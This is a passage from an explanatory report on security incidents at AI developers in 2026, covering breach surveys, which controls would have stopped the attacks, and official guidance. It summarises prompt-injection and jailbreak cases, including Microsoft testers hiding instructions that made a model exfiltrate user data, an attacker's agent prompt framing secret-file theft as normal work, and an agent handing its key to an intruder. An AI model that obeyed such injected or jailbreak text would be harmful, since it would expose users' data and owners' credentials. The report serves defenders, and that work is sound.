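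A company in Novo Nordisk's position gets very little for its money. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it on one file, but paying for silence buys a delay at most, as it would have with Mistral's code. A delay is worth something for a drug formula or a model, which loses value as competitors catch up and patents are filed. But $25 million is a high price for it, and the stolen personal data stays sensitive for longer than a year or two.

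Novo Nordisk can also keep using its models after the leak. If the leaked copies are genuine, anyone else can use them too, and the company cannot recall them.

### The RAID-AI self-assessment

In October 2026 the security specialists Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu released the Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems (RAID-AI), a free tool that helps companies judge how ready they are for attacks like these. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Karimi developed it with Govindarajulu over two years. Both also lead a project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to list the components of AI systems.

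A security team uses a web tool to rate its own company from zero to five on each of a list of protective measures. Some measures are general, such as recovery and staff training, and others concern AI data, tools and models in use. The tool turns the ratings into charts and a report of the weakest areas, and links each measure to existing US government guidance. It also lets the team map attacks using catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS.

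Karimi told Poireault that ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly starting to happen, and gave two examples. The first, the alleged theft at Novo Nordisk, was data extortion, with no sign that anyone encrypted files. The second was a 2025 report of ransomware gangs using data poisoning. Victims of an attack that combined ransomware with poisoning would not know whether to trust their files even after restoring them, but Poireault gives no details of a case.

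RAID-AI does not connect to a company's systems or ask for its documents. This makes it easy to try, and a company doesn't have to reveal its weaknesses to an outsider. It also means nobody checks the answers. A team that has made weekly backups for two years will probably give itself a high mark for recovery, even if nobody has ever tried to restore one.

A restore test shows more reliably whether the company can recover. The team restores a recent backup to a clean machine, without using any account that an intruder could have reached. It compares the files with hashes stored elsewhere, loads the model and runs the tests that the model passed before release. It should also start a short training run from the restored checkpoint and data, because loading the model shows only that the weights survived. The company may need the other files to build the next version.

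## Do real attackers prefer ordinary intrusion to attacks on the model itself?

Mistral, Mercor and Fireworks AI lost files in 2026 to thieves who used contaminated software packages, stolen credentials or a supplier's machines. As far as anyone has reported, none of the thieves had to fool a model. Some specialists conclude that AI security is mostly ordinary IT security, and that a developer that guards its servers and passwords has dealt with most of the danger. Others reply that models have weaknesses that no software update can remove, so protecting them is a separate discipline.

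### The case for ordinary security

The first side takes its slogan from the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would change a model's answer, and many academic methods of making adversarial examples depend on it. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident in which someone had used gradients or adversarial examples.

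Apruzzese and colleagues then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that criminals had used for decades, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

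One explanation is that attackers choose whichever route to their goal takes the least money and work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the winners may have spent more working time to use fewer queries. Academic papers mostly ignore that time. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's work.

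The phishing data comes from one company and one kind of detector, and when the researchers asked whether real attackers compute gradients, their answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)". The study shows that attackers avoid difficult methods, but not that they leave models alone, since whoever stretched those logos used an image editor rather than mathematics to attack a model.

Microsoft's testers reached a similar view after more than 80 operations in which they attacked AI products to find their faults (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that reads images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture.

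Another product, which processed video, was vulnerable because of an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, rather than its model. A malicious video file could have made the service access internal systems. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. This is good evidence that old flaws persist in new AI products, but testers choose what to try, so their results are weak evidence of how often criminals exploit such flaws.

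Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a specialised defence is worth its price. Training a model to resist adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost. If every attack fools the ordinary model, attacks gain nothing against the resistant one, and all mistakes cost the same, the resistant model pays only when

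z < A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, switching to a resistant model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 0.95 percentage points. The benefit must also make up for the extra computing used in training, which this calculation leaves out. Training a resistant model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one.

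This result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary mistake cost the same. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the resistant model is the better choice by the same calculation, even at 48% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much, for example when a criminal gets a loan approved and moves the money abroad. Their advice suits most companies but may not suit a bank.

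### Weaknesses that patching cannot remove

Bullwinkel and colleagues also supply some of the best arguments for the other side. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally clean separation for language models. Microsoft's testers therefore advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including private information it can access.

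Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such prompts harder to find. They hope prompt injection will decline as the buffer overflow did. This memory error plagued software in the early 2000s, and several layers of protection have since made it much less common.

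A team that guards only the servers could miss an attack like one that Microsoft's testers carried out. They learned the names of a product's internal functions by writing prompts in a language with little training data. They hid instructions in content the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script let them copy out users' private data.

Hidden backdoors strengthen the argument, because engineers can't correct a fault that nobody can find. MITRE's Cunningham and Dotter write that traditional security models remain essential but don't fully cover the ways into an AI system. Their colleague Sundar (2026) makes the same case in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, based on incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight.

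Real attacks are less well documented than theoretical ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of prompt injection, lists thirteen named incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. It separates the wording that misled the model from the way the text reached it, and finds that much of the ingenuity went into delivery, such as hiding text from human reviewers in a web page's code. This finding can support the view that attackers prefer ordinary intrusion, since hiding a message from people is an old technique. It can also support the opposite view, since the message would be harmless if no model followed it.

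*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents. It accepts that few operational incidents have been documented and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 study for this, so it repeats the earlier finding rather than independently confirming it.

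### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reach attacks that never made the news. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. Their written descriptions give a different impression from that percentage.

| What the respondent described | Replies |
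|---|---|
| An input that misled a model | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as cryptocurrency mining or a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those cases concerned errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

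The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages don't describe the industry as a whole. Fewer than a third of them said they knew much about attacks on machine learning, and someone who doesn't know what poisoning looks like will rarely report it.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents from earlier and new reports. Many happened because an organisation had ignored ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The published accounts often gave too little information about the company and its AI system to establish the attackers' motives.

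### Three surveys and three meanings of "AI breach"

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application (IBM, 2026), compared with 13% the year before, when the study first covered the subject (IBM, 2025).

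Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the 20% is not the risk an average company faces. The definition covers a misled customer-service chatbot as well as a stolen model. The increase may reflect more attacks, but companies also have more AI to attack and are more alert to such attacks.

The causes point to ordinary security failures. Cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins were the most common, at 27% each. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. In the same study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on their models and data, so about 60% did not. The gap between 60% and 92% suggests that the controls matter, provided that both questions defined them the same way.

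However, the most expensive AI incidents involved the model directly. Prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. These averages come from a subset of roughly 120 organisations, and victims may have used the technical labels loosely. They are still a reason to treat attacks on models as a practical threat.

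In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), 44% of ransomware victims said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. According to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), the poll covered 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries. "Exploited" could mean that the attacker manipulated a model, but it could equally mean that an intruder logged in with a stolen password and asked the company's assistant where the contracts were.

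Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director and a Semperis board member, leans towards the second reading. He told CBS News that intruders have long used whatever tools they find inside a network, and that they probably still get in through the same weaknesses as before. So the survey doesn't show that AI was the way in for 44% of victims. It also had a more conventional result, that 87% of attacks compromised the systems that manage logins. This resembles the finding in the title of Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026). Semperis sells protection for those systems.

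A third figure comes from IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*. The phrase "AI-related security incident" could include an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. The 20%, 44% and 54% therefore measure different things, and averaging them would be meaningless.

### How many ATLAS cases are real?

The case-study totals for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, don't separate crimes from exercises, so they can't show what share of real attacks were ordinary intrusions. MITRE listed 33 case studies in October 2025, and the training organisation EC-Council now gives a total of 57 and calls them all "real-world". MITRE grades the evidence for techniques, not case studies. "Demonstrated" means that a technique worked in a security team's test on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that an attacker used it in a real incident.

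Raff and colleagues tried to sort the cases in 2023. They started mainly from ATLAS, dropped cases without independent details, and added some well-known examples from research, for a total of eight. The cases often involved no malicious use. In one, academics copied a translation service by querying it, and in another, researchers found a way past an antivirus product and told its maker. The list also includes Clearview's open code server, as a lapse in basic security.

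However, they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the corruption of Tay by its users. If attackers prefer simple methods, leaving out these attacks will understate how often they target models. The remaining cases still include the costly fraud against a tax authority's facial-recognition system.

### What the record leaves out

Companies hide breaches of every kind, as OpenAI did with the theft from its staff forum. They probably disclose attacks on models even less often. Many privacy laws require companies to report stolen personal data, but a company may not have to report that its chatbot followed an attacker's instructions.

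A rough calculation shows how many poisoned models could go unreported. Suppose that owners discover one in 20. If attackers had poisoned 13 models, the chance that nobody had discovered any of them would be

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

A dozen real cases could therefore have occurred without any being publicly confirmed, although the lack of confirmed cases is not evidence that they did. EU law requires certain AI logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually, so logs may not help much later.

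Security companies bias the evidence in both directions, since those that sell login protection find stolen logins and those that sell prompt filters find prompt injections. Researchers also report many exposures that may never have had a victim, such as the container registries that Trend Micro found and the Hugging Face tokens that Lasso Security tested. Most of these are ordinary security failures, so counting them as attacks makes ordinary intrusion look more common than it is.

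Basic facts can also be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked 253 public incidents involving AI agents. It confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or a model's name. One headline reported that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### Attackers who use AI agents

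AI agents could change the balance by making difficult attacks on models easier, but so far the measurements from 2026 mostly show ordinary attacks becoming easier. According to IBM, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, up 56% from the previous year, mainly for deepfake impersonation and malware, both ordinary ways of getting past people and computers. The exact share is doubtful because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware.

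Recordings of attacks are better evidence, because they don't depend on a victim's guess. Sysdig's record of the JADEPUFFER attack is one example. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes another, a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts with stolen keys, and probes for configuration files. These requests show how much attackers want access, but not how many real services they entered.

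One group sent the decoy its entire working instructions, including about 74 tools, expecting a model to carry them out. The model was to scan the internet for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Symantec's researchers found none of the individual techniques new, but thought combining them in one agent lowered the skill an operator needs.

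The instructions also contained a jailbreak, which told the model that reading secret files was normal development work and that refusing would be a betrayal. The group began with ordinary intrusion, by looking for an open server, and then attacked the model's safety training because the attackers needed the model to cooperate.

### Different goals, different routes

The evidence suggests that the choice depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker after files, money or computing power usually breaks in the ordinary way, because using a stolen key takes less effort than writing a clever prompt and gives more access. An attacker who has to get past a model, such as a phishing filter or a face check, attacks the model, usually by simple means. The evidence for the first pattern is strong for theft and extortion. The second pattern rests on fewer cases, though one of them was very expensive.

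The evidence on poisoning and hidden backdoors is too weak to support either side. Raff and colleagues rated poisoning "unrealistic" in 2023, partly because an attacker might need to change a lot of data, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues weakened that argument.

A developer that wants to protect its code, weights and data from theft therefore mostly needs ordinary security. AI security becomes a separate discipline when the developer must also determine whether a model is trustworthy or how an agent will respond to text from an untrusted source. Agents are the most likely reason for attackers to shift from ordinary intrusion to attacks on the model itself, because agents already have access that an intruder would otherwise need a password to get.

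## Which controls would have stopped these attacks, and what do they cost?

Most of these intrusions succeeded because the victim lacked one ordinary and often cheap control. Clearview AI, for example, could have secured its code server by changing a setting. A few victims would have needed several controls at once.

Intruders also reached keys in three smaller breaches in 2026. In March somebody stole a key from METR, a non-profit that tests what leading AI models can do. In April an intruder got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool that an employee had signed up for. In October somebody took customers' keys from OpenCode, which makes a programming assistant.

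| Case | Control most likely to have stopped it | What the control would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Closed registration on the code server | Keys in the code, which any genuine user could copy |
| PyTorch test version, 2022 | Pinned packages from an approved source | Users who needed that week's build |
| Tokens that Lasso Security found, 2023 | Secrets kept out of code | Tokens that leak through activity logs |
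| ShadowRay, from 2023 | No public access to the dashboard | Intruders already on the company's network |
| METR, March 2026 | Security review before an app goes online | Keys on other personal machines |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | A week's delay before installing new versions | Later steps, which Mercor has not described |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Administrator approval for outside apps | Readable secrets, if the intruder found another way in |
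| TanStack, Mistral and OpenAI, May 2026 | A week's delay before installing new versions | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
| JADEPUFFER's Langflow server, June 2026 | Patching, since a fix was over a year old | The database victim, whose password the attacker had |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Least privilege for data-processing machines | Files on the first machine |
| Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026 | Sign-in tokens valid for one service only | The forum server |
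| OpenCode, October 2026 | Removing stored keys from a system due for retirement | The way in, which OpenCode has not explained |

No single control would have protected Fireworks AI. Short-lived credentials might have stopped the thieves who entered customer accounts, but a second intrusion later that month came through a cloud provider. Linwei Ding had permission to read much of what he took from Google, so the company would have needed both tighter access limits and an alarm on uploads to personal accounts. Prime Intellect and Novo Nordisk have not explained how their intruders got in.

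### Closed registration and private networks

With closed registration, an administrator creates or approves every account, which takes a few minutes for each new colleague. Keeping internal tools off the public internet would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers, who only needed to reach a dashboard. It takes more work than closed registration, because staff must first connect to a private network and an outside partner can't simply open a link.

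A tool without a login can also be used to harm people other than its owner. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code through a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had published without a login. Modal's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), said the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

### Secrets that expire

Keeping secrets out of code is the simplest rule to state. In Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023), a GitGuardian employee describes finding OpenAI keys in less than two minutes on Replit, a site for writing and sharing programs. Keys in private code are at risk too. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group put staff turnover in the technology industry at about 20% a year, so about a fifth of the developers who can see a company's keys in its private code leave each year.

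OpenAI's advice then included moving keys into environment variables. This protects the keys from someone who copies the code, but a malicious package can read them as easily as the program that needs them can. In the Vercel breach, according to the security company Securonix, the intruder could read every variable that staff had not marked "sensitive". A secrets vault is safer because it releases a key only to a named program and can issue keys that expire within hours.

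Key expiry doesn't help while the intruder still controls the machine that fetches the next key. It also creates work for AI teams in particular, because a training run that lasts weeks has to renew its access many times, and one failed renewal can interrupt it.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job requires. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of it because the same intruder met strict permissions on most credential stores and loose ones on the shared connector. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends giving the machines that process datasets short-lived identities with narrow permissions, and a separate network. Those measures would also help against future flaws.

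People often grant too much access because a request for everything is easier to approve than a precise one. The Vercel employee signed up for an AI office program from Context AI with a work account and chose "Allow All". Thieves who broke into Context AI took the resulting token and used it to open the employee's Google account. Context AI stressed in its *Security Update* (2026) that the incident had not affected its current enterprise customers' installations. Vercel was affected through the consumer product, which Vercel's administrators could have blocked.

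### Patching fast and updating slowly

Patching, or installing fixes for known flaws, would have stopped few of the thefts in the table. Ray's missing login had no fix for about two years, and the Hacktron researchers found flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Attackers do use old flaws, though, and they use new ones quickly, as Sysdig's Langflow decoys showed.

Poisoned packages call for the opposite habit, being slow to install new versions. Pinning means recording the exact version of each package, ideally with its hash, so that the installer refuses anything else. A delay rule bars anyone from installing a version until it is, say, seven days old. The PyTorch attacker's package was available for about five days and Mistral's contaminated kits were online for a few hours, so a seven-day delay would have stopped both.

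The same kind of attack hit Axios, a package that programs use to connect to the internet. Runtime's *When supply-chain attacks meet coding agents, look out* reports that the attackers stole one maintainer's login and published two malicious versions of the package, which developers download about 100 million times a week.

A company therefore needs to install security fixes at once and delay all other updates. An attacker can exploit that exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix, so somebody still has to read the announcement and check that it is genuine. Delays also cause more problems for AI teams than for most others, since AI teams often rely on very recent versions.

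### Checks on suppliers

Before signing a contract, a company can ask how a supplier stores data, who can read it, and how soon the supplier must report a breach. Asking these questions would have taught Notion little about Fireworks' weakness, which was at the supplier's own cloud provider. A strict reporting deadline would have helped more, because Notion waited nearly two weeks for a warning.

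Giving suppliers less data is a more reliable protection. When intruders breached Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites, the breach exposed only analytics data about some users. OpenAI said this included no chats, passwords or keys. The approach would have helped less at Mercor, which needed its recordings of contractors' work for its business.

### METR's stolen key, step by step

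METR (2026) published an unusually complete account of its March theft. A researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and had deliberately put the app that controlled them online behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the app, and its login check was "fail-open", meaning it admitted everyone when it stopped working. The app was open to the internet for several days.

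METR suspects the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a model provider, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also added an SSH key to keep access, and used METR's account for three weeks. They used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

Spread evenly, that is about $29,000 a day. The table uses this rate to show how much difference each control would have made.

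| Step | What could have cut the attack off | What the attacker would still have gained |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher puts METR's key on a personal machine | A rule that keys stay on METR's own systems | The machine and its agents, but no METR key |
| The app goes online with a faulty login | A security review, or a private network | Nothing |
| The attacker asks an agent for the key | A relay that adds the key to requests outside the agent's reach | Use of the models through the app until it closed |
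| The attacker adds an SSH key | A firewall that refuses outside connections | The model key, which was already stolen |
| The attacker spends METR's credits | A spending limit or an alert | About $29,000 if METR had reacted in a day, or $200,000 in a week |

METR could not set a spending limit because the provider offered none for this kind of key at the time. METR was also using free credits, so it received no bill that might have alerted staff. Staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from their own large tests, so the theft looked like normal work.

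METR's barriers around unreleased models and confidential information did hold. This researcher could not cross them, and METR's investigators found no sign that the attacker got beyond the one key. METR has since banned its credentials from outside machines, added spending alerts where it can, and started reviewing any app that researchers want to make public.

In May, a second group tested those barriers by probing METR's public services with AI agents and trying to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only material about public models, but somebody had put some sensitive records there by mistake. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had touched the same service, but METR thinks it highly unlikely that they got any of the data.

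### OpenCode, October 2026

OpenCode's paid service, Console, lets a team use models from several companies without giving every member the keys. Console stores the keys and adds them to each request. This protects the keys from a careless team member, much as the relay in METR's case would have done, but puts many customers' keys in one place.

On 17 October OpenCode announced that an intruder had entered an old system it was shutting down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), the intruder may have obtained the keys of 1.4% of Console users. The programming tool that people install on their own computers was unaffected. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that some customers learned of the theft from their bills, and one put the loss at $1,700. Anthropic cancelled the keys it thought were compromised,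 Google suspended projects with suspicious activity, and OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to refund the credits.

OpenCode blamed a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects an expensive model's answers to train a cheaper one. Some security specialists doubted this. A thief who only wanted to resell access would have run up the same kind of bill, and OpenCode has published nothing that would distinguish the two explanations.

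During the attack, OpenCode's engineers asked commercial AI models to examine the malicious code. The code set off the models' safety filters, which blocked the requests. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said that the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours and that OpenCode ran its own defensive agents throughout. The engineers got help only after OpenAI admitted them to Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models.

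Hugging Face had met the same obstacle in July with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to Fortune (2026). It advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but says it doesn't oppose safeguards on commercial models. A provider can't easily tell a defender from an attacker by the code they submit, so checking identities in advance makes more sense than loosening the filters for everyone. A small company that has neither registered for a programme that does these checks nor prepared its own model may lose critical hours during an attack.

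### What official guidance asks of AI developers

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of their advice, such as encrypting data and limiting who can open it, would suit any company. More specifically, the agencies ask developers to record where training data came from, check its hashes when it arrives, and sign later revisions. They also count data drift, a gradual change in the information a model receives, as a security risk, though it can damage performance with no attacker involved.

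The draft cybersecurity profile that NIST released in December 2025 goes through NIST's general framework item by item and explains what differs for AI. For many items, Megas and colleagues write only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Their additions are usually needed because a model depends on more than its code. They advise developers to record changes to training data and model settings as well as software, prepare to restore earlier models and perhaps earlier datasets after an incident, and give each AI system its own traceable identity.

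The draft also ranks the priority of these items from 1 to 3, and some rankings look doubtful after the events of 2026. For securing AI systems, it gives the highest priority to managing identities and credentials, which fits the cases well. It gives the lowest to assessing critical suppliers before buying from them, although several of the year's thefts came through suppliers. Megas and colleagues stress that the lowest priority does not mean unimportant.

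NIST received more than 1,400 comments. In the *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April meeting, NIST staff proposed dropping the rankings because priorities differ between industries and would soon become outdated. They also planned to replace the phrase about standard practices, which commenters had found vague. They gave encryption as an example of a task that AI doesn't change, because encrypting stored weights is the same as encrypting any other stored data. Some commenters objected that weights are prone to theft in ways that ordinary controls don't cover. In mid-November, the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, was still at the "Reviewing Comments" stage.

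The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and later a European standard. The code's 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models. Under two of its less familiar provisions, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share and test the security of a major update as if it were a new model.

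In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA advised companies that train or test agents to use machines once and then discard them, and to use a monitored gateway that allows connections only to approved addresses, according to National Law Review. Ordinary guidance also recommends restricting networks, but these agencies tell developers to assume that their own agents will often find and use any mistake in the controls.

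The amount of advice is an obstacle. A Georgetown University project reduced 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents to 258. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, found that such documents often set goals without explaining how to reach them. They concluded that AI models are software at their core, and that companies should adapt their existing security processes wherever possible.

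### What the law requires

None of these documents binds a private developer directly, but contracts can make them mandatory. According to Mondaq, NIST's general catalogue of security controls became a requirement for many federal contractors, and the same could happen to its draft on AI data centres.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. For example, companies that follow it name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders.

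The Act's more specific security rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Providers will have to protect these against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must follow their published plans, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

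SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and quietly used them, the company would probably not have to report the loss under this provision.

### What security costs researchers

If 500 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to approvals and extra logins, the laboratory loses 125 hours a day, equal to the full-time work of about 16 people. The largest disruptions that companies have made public are much greater. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, though neither has estimated the cost in money.

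Restricting what staff can read takes time, and it can also lead researchers to repeat colleagues' failed experiments because they can't see the records. METR reduces this problem by applying its strict barriers only to unreleased models and confidential information, so people who work only with public models face few obstacles. This depends on sorting the data correctly, which METR failed to do in the database it exposed in May.

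Security measures also make developers depend on a few suppliers. A company that moves its logins, keys and software scanning to specialists usually gets better protection than it could build itself, but a flaw at one specialist can affect thousands of customers. The attack on LiteLLM, for example, began at Trivy, a security tool.

Replacing secrets also creates work for companies and their users, even when nobody has misused the secrets. The poisoned Axios package ran in an OpenAI process with access to the certificate that proves the company's Mac apps are genuine. OpenAI thought the malware had probably failed to copy the certificate but replaced it anyway, and stopped supporting the oldest versions of its apps on 8 May 2026. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI had to sign its apps with new certificates again, and Mac users had until 12 June to update.

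### Which controls have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for closed registration and for keeping internal tools off the internet, because with those controls the Clearview exposure and the ShadowRay attacks could not have happened in the same way. The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence for least privilege. Separate approval for code changes also worked at OpenAI, where Hacktron's researchers could propose a change but lacked the colleague's approval needed to put it into effect.

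The case for delaying updates is based on known poisoned packages, which were short-lived. Undetected ones may have lasted much longer. The case for expiring keys and spending limits is based on how thieves used stolen keys, but no published comparison shows how much these controls reduce losses across many companies.

Supplier questionnaires, staff training and most of the official guidance rest on expert judgement, which deserves some weight because it draws on decades of experience with other software. A certificate of compliance deserves less weight. METR's earlier controls helped it pass a SOC 2 Type I audit, in which an outside accountant checks the design of a company's security controls at one point in time. But the stolen key was on a researcher's personal machine, outside the systems METR managed.
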